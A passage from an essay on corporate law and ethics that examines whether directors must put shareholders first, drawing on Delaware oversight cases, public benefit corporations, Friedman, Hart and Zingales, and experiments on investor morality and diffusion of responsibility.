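Enforcement also depends on shareholders, whom the crime may not have hurt. Strine pointed out that mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not shareholders. The miners' families had their own claims against Massey. The shareholders wanted the directors to reimburse the company for what the disaster had cost it, which their expert put at between $900 million and $1.4 billion. If the mine had not exploded, there would have been much less to recover, so shareholders mostly have a reason to sue when law-breaking goes wrong. Even then, they may not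 want too clear a win, because proof that Massey's directors had flouted the law could have exposed the company to larger fines and punitive damages.

Strine was careful about blame, remarking that every self-aware adult in a society that uses so much energy "has coal on his conscience". No court decided whether the directors had been disloyal. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017), another judge dismissed the suit because the shareholders had lost the right to bring it when they exchanged their Massey shares in the sale. By then, a federal jury had convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he had been sentenced to a year in prison.

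### What a board has to find out

Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, considered how much directors have to find out about whether their company is obeying the law. If they had no duty to find out, they could avoid knowingly breaking the law by staying uninformed.

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law prohibited it from paying doctors to refer patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. It paid doctors for advice and research, and some of them also referred patients to it. Prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark sold, and that he did almost none of the consulting described in his contract. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Its shareholders sued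 the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

The parties had agreed to settle, so Allen had to judge only whether the settlement was fair, which depended on how strong the claim was. He thought directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for getting information to them. But only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show that they hadn't tried, and he saw "a very low probability" that Caremark's directors had breached any such duty. The company had a guide to lawful contracts that lawyers reviewed every year, an internal audit plan and an ethics hotline. The settlement added a committee of four directors, who would meet at least four times a year to check compliance.

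The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Shareholders can win if the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, the shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, not just that they were careless. This is why Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. A director who attended the meetings and read the reports is fairly safe, even if the reports were bad.

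She isn't completely safe, however. Under an earlier settlement, Massey had a safety committee that reported to its board every quarter. Strine still found it plausible that the directors had followed the procedure without making a real effort, because they knew of the convictions, yet the violations continued. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, judges have become more receptive to these claims in recent years. The best-known example is a 2019 case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

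This duty bears on both the legal argument and the argument from divided responsibility. The board of the large water heater firm never learned about the valve. That is less likely to happen when a board has to set up a reporting system. But courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law and to safety risks that regulators already police, so directors who never hear about a lawful but dangerous valve have probably not breached the duty.

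### Having regard in Britain

In Britain the main rule is section 172 of the Companies Act 2006. A director must act in the way she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members (in a business company, the shareholders) as a whole. In doing so, she must "have regard" to matters including the long term, employees, relationships with suppliers and customers, the community, the environment, and the company's reputation for high standards of conduct.

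The reformers who designed the rule called it enlightened shareholder value. They considered and rejected making the other groups' interests ends in themselves. Ministers told Parliament that for a commercial company, success would normally mean a long-term increase in value. The aim is therefore close to Delaware's, but a British board must consider its customers, whereas a Delaware board may do so when it would help the shareholders. A British board that never considered the scalded children would be in breach, but one that considered them and then decided against a recall on financial grounds probably would not be.

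Directors owe this duty to the company, so it is normally the company that has to sue, through its board or, if it has failed, a liquidator. A shareholder can bring a claim on the company's behalf only with a court's permission, and employees, customers and neighbours can't bring one. In 2023 the environmental law charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The judge refused. He thought the directors were better placed than a court to weigh the many considerations, and suspected that ClientEarth was pursuing its own policy agenda.

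Section 172 also requires directors to promote any purposes their company has besides benefiting its members. British founders could therefore write a conscience of sorts into a company's constitution, but most don't.

### Permission without a duty

More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many of the rest followed during the hostile takeovers of that decade, often with the support of managers who didn't want their companies taken over. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary companies.

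Pennsylvania's current version goes further than most. Directors there don't have to treat any group's interests as dominant, including the shareholders'. A Pennsylvania board could order the unprofitable recall and give its real reason. The legal argument against corporate conscience therefore fails in Pennsylvania, and is at least doubtful in the other states with such statutes, depending on the wording and how courts read it.

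These laws permit directors to consider groups such as workers but don't require it. New York's statute expressly creates no duty to anyone to consider the groups it lists. Workers can't sue a board for ignoring them, though shareholders have a harder time suing a board that takes workers into account. Directors can rely on the same section whether they want to close the plant or save it.

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined how directors used this freedom in more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states with constituency statutes. The companies' leaders bargained for a better price for shareholders, and often for payments or jobs for themselves. They obtained very little for employees or anyone else, although private equity buyers often cut staff. This is fairly damning, since the statutes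 were largely meant for takeovers. But directors selling a company are about to leave it, and they might make more use of their discretion while they still have to work with the staff.

### Bondholders and workers

Canada's Supreme Court rejected a shareholders-first rule in 2008, in a dispute much like the one over Revlon's noteholders. The board of BCE, a telecommunications group, had agreed to sell the company for C$42.75 a share, about 40% above the market price. The buyers planned to borrow heavily and have BCE's subsidiary Bell Canada guarantee about C$30 billion of the debt. Bell Canada's existing bonds lost about 20% of their value on average, and the bondholders sued.

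The bondholders lost. The court held that directors owe their duty to the corporation, and that no one group's interests automatically prevail, even in a sale. But it also said directors should treat everyone affected fairly, as befits "a responsible corporate citizen". It found that BCE's directors had considered the bondholders and had reasonable grounds for going ahead, and that the bondholders could have negotiated better protection in their contracts.

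Canadian law also gave the bondholders their own claim, the oppression remedy, which lets a court intervene if a company unfairly disregards the interests of its shareholders, creditors, directors or officers. Revlon's noteholders had much less protection. But the remedy doesn't list employees or customers, so a scalded child would have to rely on ordinary injury law.

German law instead gives employees votes. A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can remove them. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, employees' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board. The chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, breaks ties. Managers must act for the good of the company, which German lawyers usually understand to include the good of its shareholders, its workers and, to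 some extent, the public.

If the managers breach their duties, the supervisory board can sue them on the company's behalf, so the employees' representatives on the board have a say in whether to sue. Shareholders who hold 1% of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court for permission to bring the claim themselves. People who live near the factory have no seat on the board and can't bring a claim under company law.

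Employees with votes will presumably protect jobs, but they may share the shareholders' interest in selling a harmful product. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the shareholder votes. The company still sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

### A public benefit in the charter

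Since 2013, Delaware has let founders form a public benefit corporation, or PBC, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter must also name one or more specific public benefits. These can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders.

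Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. It assigns no weights to the three. If the water heater company were a PBC, its directors would have to consider the children even if the named benefit were a different one, such as saving energy, and they could order the recall for the children's sake.

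Section 365(b) protects directors who have done the balancing. A court must treat a director as having fulfilled her duties to the company and its shareholders if her decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the business judgment rule, except that directors no longer have to connect every decision to the shareholders' benefit. The chair described earlier announced that a cleaner factory process would cost $10 million, that the company would get nothing for it, and that the board did not care. In a PBC he could defend stating the cost and the lack of return, but he should not say that the board did not care, because the shareholders' money is still one of the interests he has to balance.

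Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to people just because the company affects them or they have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a listed company worth $10 billion, this reduces the threshold from $200 million to $2 million. Investors in an unlisted company of the same size would still need $200 million in shares.

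Shareholders who sue will probably recover little from the directors personally. Where the charter excuses careless directors from paying damages, section 365(c) extends that protection to directors who fail to balance the required interests, unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the company's objectives for the public benefit and the people it affects, the standards it uses to measure its progress, and how well it has met those objectives. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

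### MPower's lenders

For more than a decade, judges said very little about any of this. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) was the first ruling on how the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors apply when control of the company changes hands.

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students so that they can study in the United States. Its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money from investors. On January 20, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. They already owned 25.5% of MPower's shares, and it owed them nearly $109 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million on the condition that they could convert that debt into shares at $2.04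 each, a price that later rose to $2.25.

Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. At that price, $109 million would have bought about 7 million shares, but at $2.25 it would buy about 48 million. After the conversion the funds would own nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the outline on January 31 but did not agree to deal only with the funds. Two directors whom Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. The board appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital. They told Gordian to look for the same amount of money on terms that diluted the other shareholders less. Bidders had from March 6 to March 15 to examine the company's records and make an offer. A group of existing shareholders offered $20 million, and Gordian turned them down.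 The company's lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the shares wrote to the board asking for one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote. By then the new loan had grown to about $28 million, and the funds had obtained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new borrowing, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

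Shareholders with nearly 30% of the company sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding the breach. Everyone seems to have accepted that the *Revlon* rule about getting the best price would have applied in an ordinary company. Cook noted that Delaware's courts have never been clear about whether *Revlon* sets a standard of conduct or a standard of review.

Cook concluded that the rule can't apply to a PBC as a standard of conduct, because directors can't make the sale price their one objective while also balancing it against other interests, as section 365(a) requires. It might still apply as a standard of review, in a modified form he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. Selling control of a company can tempt directors to favour themselves, and a public benefit in the charter doesn't remove that temptation. A judge might therefore ask whether the directors' balancing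 fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook didn't decide whether courts should adopt this test, because the shareholders' claim failed under section 365(b).

The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence, the level of carelessness needed under the business judgment rule. Cook assumed for the sake of argument that a stricter test might govern whether the committee was "informed", but the complaint still fell short. It challenged only the search for a better deal, which concerned the shareholders' money, and included nothing about what the committee knew of the other two interests. The shareholders argued in a later brief that no balancing had taken place, but they had no facts to support this and had never used their right to ask for the company's records. They also could not claim that nobody sensible would approve the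 deal. Cook read that standard to mean waste, which is giving something away for literally nothing, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

Section 365(b) treats directors who meet its conditions as having fulfilled their duties, so the directors had committed no breach that the funds could have helped with. Cook dismissed both claims permanently.

The decision is weaker authority than some headlines suggested. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster note that the result did not depend on what Cook said about *Revlon*, and Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) warns against reading too much into a case in which the plaintiffs conceded so much. The Delaware Supreme Court could also disagree. But it is hard to see how any court could reconcile a duty to get the highest price with the words of section 365(a).

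### Whether anyone can insist

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised the ruling by saying that directors of a public benefit corporation "can and must" balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The "can", at least, is secure, because these directors may openly spend company money on strangers, and the argument that the law forbids it fails for them.

The word "must" is also in the statute, and it will matter to a director who wants to obey the law. She breaches her duty if she never considers MPower's students, whom she could ignore at an ordinary company whenever they made no difference to profits.

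A director who doesn't care about the students has less to worry about, because they can't sue her. Shareholders can, but most will do so only when they have lost money. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint against MPower's committee used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what type of company MPower was. One plaintiff, the non-profit Educational Testing Service, is known for the TOEFL English test and so had some reason to care about foreign students, but nobody told the court whether the deal was good or bad for them. It may well have been good, since it kept their lender in business.

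Cook's remarks on what "informed" means could weaken the duty further. He wrote that plaintiffs must allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about "the three interests" they have to balance. Gibson Dunn takes this to mean that plaintiffs must allege a failure on all three. Morrison Foerster suggests that a director might then defend herself by showing that she had considered any one of them. On that reading, a board that studied the price carefully but never mentioned the students would be safe, and section 365(a) would require very little. Cook probably didn't intend this, because he was explaining why a complaint that discussed only money was inadequate. If a later plaintiff had minutes showing that the board had ignored the students, the judge would have good reason to read Cook more narrowly.

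For now, the duty to consider outsiders affects companies mainly when some shareholders want it to. A charitable foundation with 2% of the shares could ask a court to make the board take the public benefit seriously, and a founder with a large stake could choose directors who already did. But shareholders can also abandon the benefit. Gibson Dunn notes that Delaware originally required a supermajority of shareholders to approve turning a PBC into an ordinary company, but removed that requirement in 2020. If MPower's lenders convert their debt, they will have about 85% of the votes and the right to appoint seven directors, which should let them remove the commitment to students from the charter.

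## Whether managers have a moral reason to put shareholders first

Delaware lets founders opt out of putting shareholders first by forming a public benefit corporation, and its legislature could drop the rule for ordinary companies. A director might therefore ask whether she has a moral reason to follow the rule as well as a legal one. Miller's comparison with the bank teller who embezzles for famine relief suggests that she does. If he is right, a manager who leaves faulty water heaters in people's homes to save shareholders the cost of a recall may be following her conscience, since the money isn't hers to spend.

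### Friedman's argument

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), published in the New York Times. He begins by saying that only people can have responsibilities. A company is an artificial person and may have "artificial responsibilities", but anyone who talks about the social responsibility of business has to say which people should do what, and they usually mean executives.

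Friedman says an executive is an employee of the people who own the business, and his job is to run it as they wish. Owners will generally want to make as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of ...", which include both laws and ethical customs. People who set up a hospital or a school want something else, and their manager should provide that instead. Friedman's argument for pursuing profit therefore depends on what most owners want, not on profit being valuable in itself.

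Friedman then imagines an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, or spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interests require. The executive is spending the shareholders' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages fall. In effect he is levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is a government's job. Elections, legislatures and courts control how governments tax and spend, but this executive has only "general exhortations from on high". Running a company also doesn't make him an expert on inflation. Friedman concludes that if executives are going to act as civil servants, the public should choose them through a political process.

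None of this stops an executive from acting on his conscience as a private individual. He can give away his salary, refuse to work for particular companies, or resign. A sole owner can spend her profits as she likes, so Friedman would not object to the one who recalled her water heaters because they troubled her. He also accepts that a company may improve its town to attract staff, although he dislikes this being called social responsibility.

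### Whose money and whose harm

Friedman's premise that the executive is the shareholders' employee is legally inaccurate, because the company employs him and shareholders ordinarily can't give him orders. But this only slightly weakens the argument, which requires only that shareholders handed over their money on an understanding about how it would be used. Similarly, a trustee shouldn't spend the trust fund on her favourite cause, even though she isn't the beneficiary's employee.

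His reference to ethical custom matters more, but he never says what custom includes. Many people would agree that it requires a manufacturer to fix a product it learns is scalding children, whatever the law says. If so, Friedman's executive would have to order the recall even at a loss, which is more than Delaware law allows. But he ends the article with a narrower formula from his earlier book *Capitalism and Freedom*, in which business must stick to open and free competition "without deception or fraud". Under that formula, an executive who told no lies could leave the valves alone. His pollution example also supports the narrower reading, because he treats spending beyond what the law and the company's interests require as a tax, without asking whether custom requires it.

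The comparison with taxation works better for gifts than for harm. A board that gives $10 million to an opera house has used money that shareholders could have given away themselves, perhaps to something they like better. But suppose a company is worth $100 million if the directors run it cleanly and $110 million if they run it dirtily, and the dirty method does $30 million of harm to people downstream. Friedman would say that directors who choose the clean method are taxing the shareholders $10 million. The people downstream could reply that directors who choose the dirty method are taking $30 million from them, and that they didn't elect the directors. We would have to decide whether the shareholders were entitled to the extra $10 million before we could call only one of these a tax.

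Friedman would leave that decision to the legislature. He says that people who want companies to do more than the law requires have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and are trying to get their way undemocratically. That complaint is fair when voters have rejected the cause, but less fair when nobody in the legislature has heard of the valve or when the people downstream live in another country.

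He also weakens the comparison by predicting that shareholders will fire a generous executive and that customers and workers will leave for less scrupulous firms. Few people can dismiss a tax collector or choose another one. The comparison is strongest when managers conceal what they are doing.

An executive who knows nothing about inflation may still know a great deal about his own company's valves, and probably knew it before any regulator did. Friedman's point about expertise is therefore a good reason for companies to avoid grand causes, but a poor reason to ignore the damage they do themselves.

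### One goal, and someone else to set the limits

Another defence rests on the shareholders' residual claim, their right to what is left after the company has met its other obligations, rather than on ownership. If contracts give everyone else adequate protection, and the law charges the company for any harm to outsiders, then a larger remainder for shareholders means a larger total for everybody. Directors don't have to weigh anyone's interests, because prices and penalties already reflect them. With a $30 million pollution tax, the dirty version of the company in the example would be worth $80 million instead of $110 million, so even a board that cared only about profit would run the company cleanly.

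A single goal should also make managers easier to judge. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager who must serve several groups has no principled way to choose between them, and so can excuse almost any result. She can tell disappointed shareholders she was protecting jobs, and tell laid-off workers she was protecting the climate. Public benefit corporations are open to this objection, since Delaware's statute sets no weights for the interests their directors must balance. But long-term value is hard to measure too, and the factory's directors could have defended either process as more profitable.

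The defence's assumptions about the law are easier to challenge. Without a pollution tax, the dirty company makes $110 million and does $30 million of harm, for a net gain of $80 million, while the clean one makes $100 million and does no harm. A board that maximises value would therefore choose to pollute, leaving society $20 million worse off. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give several reasons to expect gaps like this in the law. Political processes are often inefficient, and some standards, such as treating workers with dignity, are difficult to write into a regulation. In the United States, the Supreme Court has also made it hard for legislators to restrict gun ownership or corporate spending on political campaigns.

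Companies can also try to change the rules. The tax would reduce the value of the company in the example from $110 million to $100 million, since the directors would respond by running it cleanly. If they care only about value, they should be willing to pay a lobbyist up to $10 million to be sure of defeating the tax. The people downstream have $30 million at stake, but if there are 300,000 of them, each stands to lose only $100, and hardly anyone would hire a lobbyist for that. A board that tells critics to take their complaints to the government may be paying to make sure the government does nothing, a worry Strine came to share.

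In the lecture *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, which shares the paper's title, Zingales (2019) asks whether the investor Carl Icahn should abstain from lobbying even if abstaining reduces value. Friedman would find it awkward to say yes, because asking executives not to lobby for bad laws would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. For the same reason, he declines to tell them to stop presenting self-interest as social responsibility.

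The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that if profit-seeking is justified because competitive markets usually make people better off, managers should not seek profit by exploiting market failures, such as pollution that nobody has to pay for. This view keeps most of the efficiency argument but requires managers to do much more than obey the law.

### What owners cannot authorise

People also can't authorize an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. If it would be wrong for the owner of the water heater firm to leave the valves in place, she can't make it right by hiring a manager to leave them there for her. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster named this objection after an old maxim of property law, *nemo dat quod non habet*, which means that nobody can give what they don't have. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle doesn't become its owner, because the thief didn't own it.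 Likewise, if no shareholder has a right to endanger the children, a thousand shareholders together can't give a manager that right.

Friedman accepts part of this when he says that owners' wishes must stay within law and ethical custom. The objection goes further, because an act can be wrong even if neither law nor custom yet forbids it. But the objection does not entitle managers to spend the company's money on whatever they think is right. A manager who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong should probably resign from the sausage company instead of using its money to switch production to vegetarian food. Nor does the objection require charity. An owner who keeps her $10 million instead of giving it to the opera usually wrongs nobody, and a manager can keep it for her without doing wrong.

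Defenders of shareholder primacy sometimes compare managers to defence lawyers, who try to win acquittals for clients they believe are guilty. We accept this because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge oversees both. Managers might similarly be justified in arguing for shareholders, but only if regulators actually speak for everyone else. If no safety rule covers a particular valve, for example, no regulator is protecting the people it could injure.

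### Value and welfare

Hart and Zingales accept that managers of many public companies should do what shareholders want, but they think Friedman was wrong about what shareholders want. People who own shares also buy electric cars, free-range chicken and fair-trade coffee. Hart and Zingales see no reason why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution wouldn't want her company to do the same. They conclude that managers should maximise shareholder welfare, including shareholders' moral concerns, instead of shareholder value.

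Friedman could reply that companies should make the money and let shareholders decide which good causes to spend it on. Hart and Zingales agree when the good cause is a charity, since shareholders can donate to it themselves. They disagree when the harm is inseparable from the way the company makes its money. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who object could give their dividends to gun control campaigns, but not selling the magazines would probably be more effective. Similarly, the company in the river example can prevent $30 million of harm by giving up $10 million, and its shareholders are unlikely to be able to undo that much harm for $10 million once the waste is in the water.

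Zingales also quotes Ed Stack, head of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, who said of a decision about gun sales, "I don't really care what the financial implication is". The factory chair said something similar. Hart and Zingales think directors already have a legal duty to maximise shareholder welfare, but Laster later ruled otherwise in *McRitchie*, at least for ordinary Delaware companies. Their proposal is therefore better understood as a change to the law.

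Maximizing shareholder welfare would also leave outsiders dependent on the shareholders' sympathies. If the owners of the water heater company don't care about scalded children, a recall doesn't increase their welfare. Leaving the valves in place would still be wrong, so Goodpaster's objection applies to shareholder welfare as well as to shareholder value.

### How a company of decent people turns dirty

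Hart and Zingales use a simple model to explain why a company might behave worse than its shareholders would like. When a shareholder feels responsible for a decision, she considers her share of the profit and subtracts her share of the harm, multiplied by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 that measures how much she cares. She therefore prefers the clean method if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × harm.

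For the company in the example, this means 100 > 110 − 30λ, so she votes for clean if λ is more than one third.

Suppose the company has 1,000 shareholders with equal stakes, and λ is 1 for all of them. Each weighs a thousandth of the harm, or $30,000, against $10,000 of extra profit. A vote makes a difference only if it is pivotal, meaning that it alone changes the outcome, so each shareholder votes for what she would want in that case. Since the harm she counts is larger than the profit, everyone votes for the clean option.

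Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $105,000 for each shareholder's stake, which values the company at $105 million. The offer is unconditional, so he will buy whatever shares people sell him. If he gets more than half, he will switch to the dirty method and force the remaining shareholders to sell at $100,000 each.

A shareholder should sell whether she expects the bid to fail or succeed, because she gains $5,000 either way. If it fails, she can take the $105,000 and buy an equal stake back for $100,000. If it succeeds, she would have received only $100,000 by not selling. Her own sale will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. If the chance that it does is 1 in 1,000, the $30,000 of harm counts for only $30 in her decision.

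So all the shareholders sell, and the bidder pays $105 million for a company that is now worth $110 million. Each shareholder gets an extra $5,000, but she would have voted against this outcome, which does $30 million of harm to the people downstream.

Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and they argue that takeovers don't reverse it. Someone who bought a polluting company for $110 million and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100 million. Because the buyer would bear the whole $10 million loss, everyone who cares about the river would rather someone else bought the company and cleaned it up.

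This depends partly on what kind of conscience shareholders have. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. A shareholder who also felt guilty about pollution she could stop might launch a rescue bid, but only if she already owned more than a third of the company, because the model makes her guilt proportional to her stake. Followers of Kant, who ask what would happen if everyone did as they did, would turn down the $5,000 and, if they held enough shares, block the bid. Hart and Zingales point out that such people would also never sell an overpriced car or shirk at work, and that most of economics would have to change.

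Takeovers of this kind have also mostly ended in the United States. Delaware bidders can no longer easily pay holdouts much less than the original offer, so a shareholder who expects a bid to succeed has less reason to rush to sell. Poison pills in effect make a bidder win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders give the harm full weight when they vote.

Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because boards and fund managers believe they must maximise value. They cite Martin Shkreli, whose company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and who reportedly said that Delaware law required him to maximise his shareholders' return. He could easily have justified keeping the price down by pointing to the damage an increase would do to the company's reputation. Fund managers matter more than they did when Friedman wrote, because institutions held 16% of publicly traded American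 shares then and 60% by the time of Hart and Zingales's paper. Nobody asks a teacher whose pension fund owns part of a polluting factory whether she cares about the river.

Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on broad questions of policy, perhaps whenever holders of 5% of the shares propose one. Specialised funds could vote on behalf of people who don't want to study every issue. American rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses.

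Friedman objected to this idea in advance. When activists were trying to win over General Motors shareholders, he said the activists wanted to tax the other shareholders for their own causes. A shareholder who loses a vote does pay for something she opposed. But if managers must maximise value, a shareholder who would give up some profit for a cleaner river also loses, without getting a vote. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders disagree enough about social questions, maximising value might be the best practical compromise.

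A clean company may also lose its customers to a dirtier rival, and then the shareholders have given up their profits and the river is no cleaner. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway, and leave the question open.

### What investors pay for

The model assumes that investors who care about harm will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company, as long as they are not responsible for what it does. Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) report a relevant experiment in *The moral preferences of investors*. Between 2019 and 2023 they recruited people online and kept the 832 who could correctly answer every question in a quiz about the rules. Each participant received $2 to invest and picked a charity, such as the World Wildlife Fund, for which the experimenters set aside $1.

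She then bid for a share in each of three invented companies. One paid out all its profit as a dividend, another gave between 10 and 50 cents of its profit to the charity, and the third took between 10 and 50 cents from the charity and added it to the dividend. A spinning wheel set the price at random. If her bid was higher than the price, she bought the share at that price, so her best strategy was to bid exactly what the share was worth to her.

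For 487 of the participants, the charity gained or lost the same amount whether or not they bought the share. Someone who cared only about consequences would have ignored the charity, since her bid couldn't affect it. Yet bids rose by 37 cents for every extra dollar for the charity. They rose by only 61 cents for every extra dollar of dividend, probably because people weren't paying full attention. Dividing 37 by 61 to correct for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that participants valued a dollar for the charity about as much as 61 cents for themselves.

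The participants wanted a discount on shares in a harmful company even when they had no influence over the harm. This supports Hart and Zingales's view that shareholders care about more than money, but counts against their assumption that owning such shares doesn't in itself bother shareholders.

For the other participants, the charity gained or lost money only if they bought the share. Their bids rose by 55 cents for every dollar to the charity. If impact made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 37 and 55 cents would turn up by chance about one time in eight, so the experiment leaves open whether people cared about impact. *The Moral Preferences of Investors: Experimental Evidence* (Landier, Sastry and Thesmar) concludes that concern for impact was negligible in this setting, which is too strong. Among participants with a college education, the gap was slightly wider,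 at 33 cents against 55.

The stakes were small, although multiplying them by five made little difference. Oddly, people paid extra for shares in a generous company even though the extra money went to the experimenters. Most participants could donate directly to the charity at the end, but only 174 of those 718 did. Participants seem to have cared what sort of company they owned, which is different from caring about the charity.

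Such feelings would not prevent the takeover of the clean company. A shareholder who dislikes owning a polluter can sell to the bidder, which leaves her with $105,000 and no stake in one. The bidder might get a lower price if he later tried to sell the company to people like her, but he could look for buyers who don't mind. Hart and Zingales similarly object that divestment may move shares in harmful companies to the people who care least.

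### What managers do with other people's money

Friedman feared that executives with a social conscience would be generous at their shareholders' expense. Szymczak (2026), in *Delegated Social Responsibility*, tested this with an experiment in which some participants, the principals, hired others as agents. The principal offered a flat wage and set an unenforceable target. The agent then chose how much effort to put in and whether to move money to or from a third party. *Robbing Peter to pay Paul* describes a very similar design in which the third party was a charity, and the agent could donate the principal's money to it or take its money for the principal.

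On average, Szymczak's agents took money from the third party rather than giving the principals' money away, and agents with more prosocial traits gave no more than the others. The principals had set targets with ethical limits, and the contract's terms affected what agents did even though nobody could enforce them. This is mildly encouraging for Hart and Zingales, because it suggests managers might respond if shareholders told them what they wanted.

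*Robbing Peter to pay Paul* also reports that prosocial agents generated the largest economic surplus, but that principals still had a financial incentive to hire selfish agents, presumably because selfish agents took more from the charity. In the experiments in Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's *Self-interest Through Delegation*, recipients likewise got much less when people hired agents to decide how much to share.

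In the laboratory, then, agents' loyalty to principals posed a greater risk to outsiders than their generosity posed to principals. Real executives have some temptations that these agents lacked, such as giving company money to a museum that will put the executive's name on a building. But many executives receive much of their pay in shares, which gives them a reason to side with shareholders that Szymczak's agents, who earned flat wages, did not have.

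## How responsibility is spread across a large company

Szymczak's agents each worked for one principal and could see exactly what the third party stood to lose. People in a large company are rarely in that position. The decision to leave a faulty valve in a water heater may pass through dozens of people, and each can sincerely say afterwards that it wasn't really hers. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. They use the term to mean either that people feel less responsible when many others take part or that each person actually is less accountable.

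### Four different excuses

An employee of the water heater company might say that she played only a small part, that it would have happened without her, or that she didn't know. She might also say nothing, because nobody is in a position to ask her. People often confuse these, but any one of them can be true when the others are false.

Suppose the company sells 100,000 heaters and the valve scalds one child for every 10,000 sold. A saleswoman who sells forty heaters adds an average of 0.004 injuries, a small but real contribution. Most staff contribute on this scale, as do shareholders who bought newly issued shares and so paid for a small part of the factory. Managers and directors contribute more because their decisions affect all 100,000 heaters, although a director may think of herself as only one of nine board members.

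Someone can contribute a great deal to an outcome that would have happened without them. If nine directors vote unanimously against recalling a line of heaters, any one of them could have switched sides without changing the result. The same goes for a shareholder with one vote in a thousand. Managers and staff often can't change the outcome because they are replaceable. If a saleswoman refuses to sell the heaters, a colleague will probably sell them.

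Not knowing about a problem can excuse even someone whose decision would have fixed it. The water heater company's board could have ordered a recall but didn't know about the fault, and the engineer who knew about it couldn't order one. The managers in between may have seen only a budget or a complaint rate. Shareholders usually know the least, especially when they own shares through a pension fund.

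A person may act knowingly and decisively and still never have to answer for it. Limited liability protects shareholders' other assets, and courts rarely hold directors liable for poor oversight. A manager may have retired before the first injury, and a junior employee may have followed the procedure or have too little money to be worth suing. None of this determines whether they did wrong, but people may be readier to do something if they expect never to answer for it.

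Sending every injury report to the board would therefore do nothing about a director who knows about the valve and thinks her vote makes no difference.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what people do when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. They offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between receiving €10 and having a healthy young mouse gassed, or receiving nothing and letting it live for about two years. Everyone first watched a video of mice being gassed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money.

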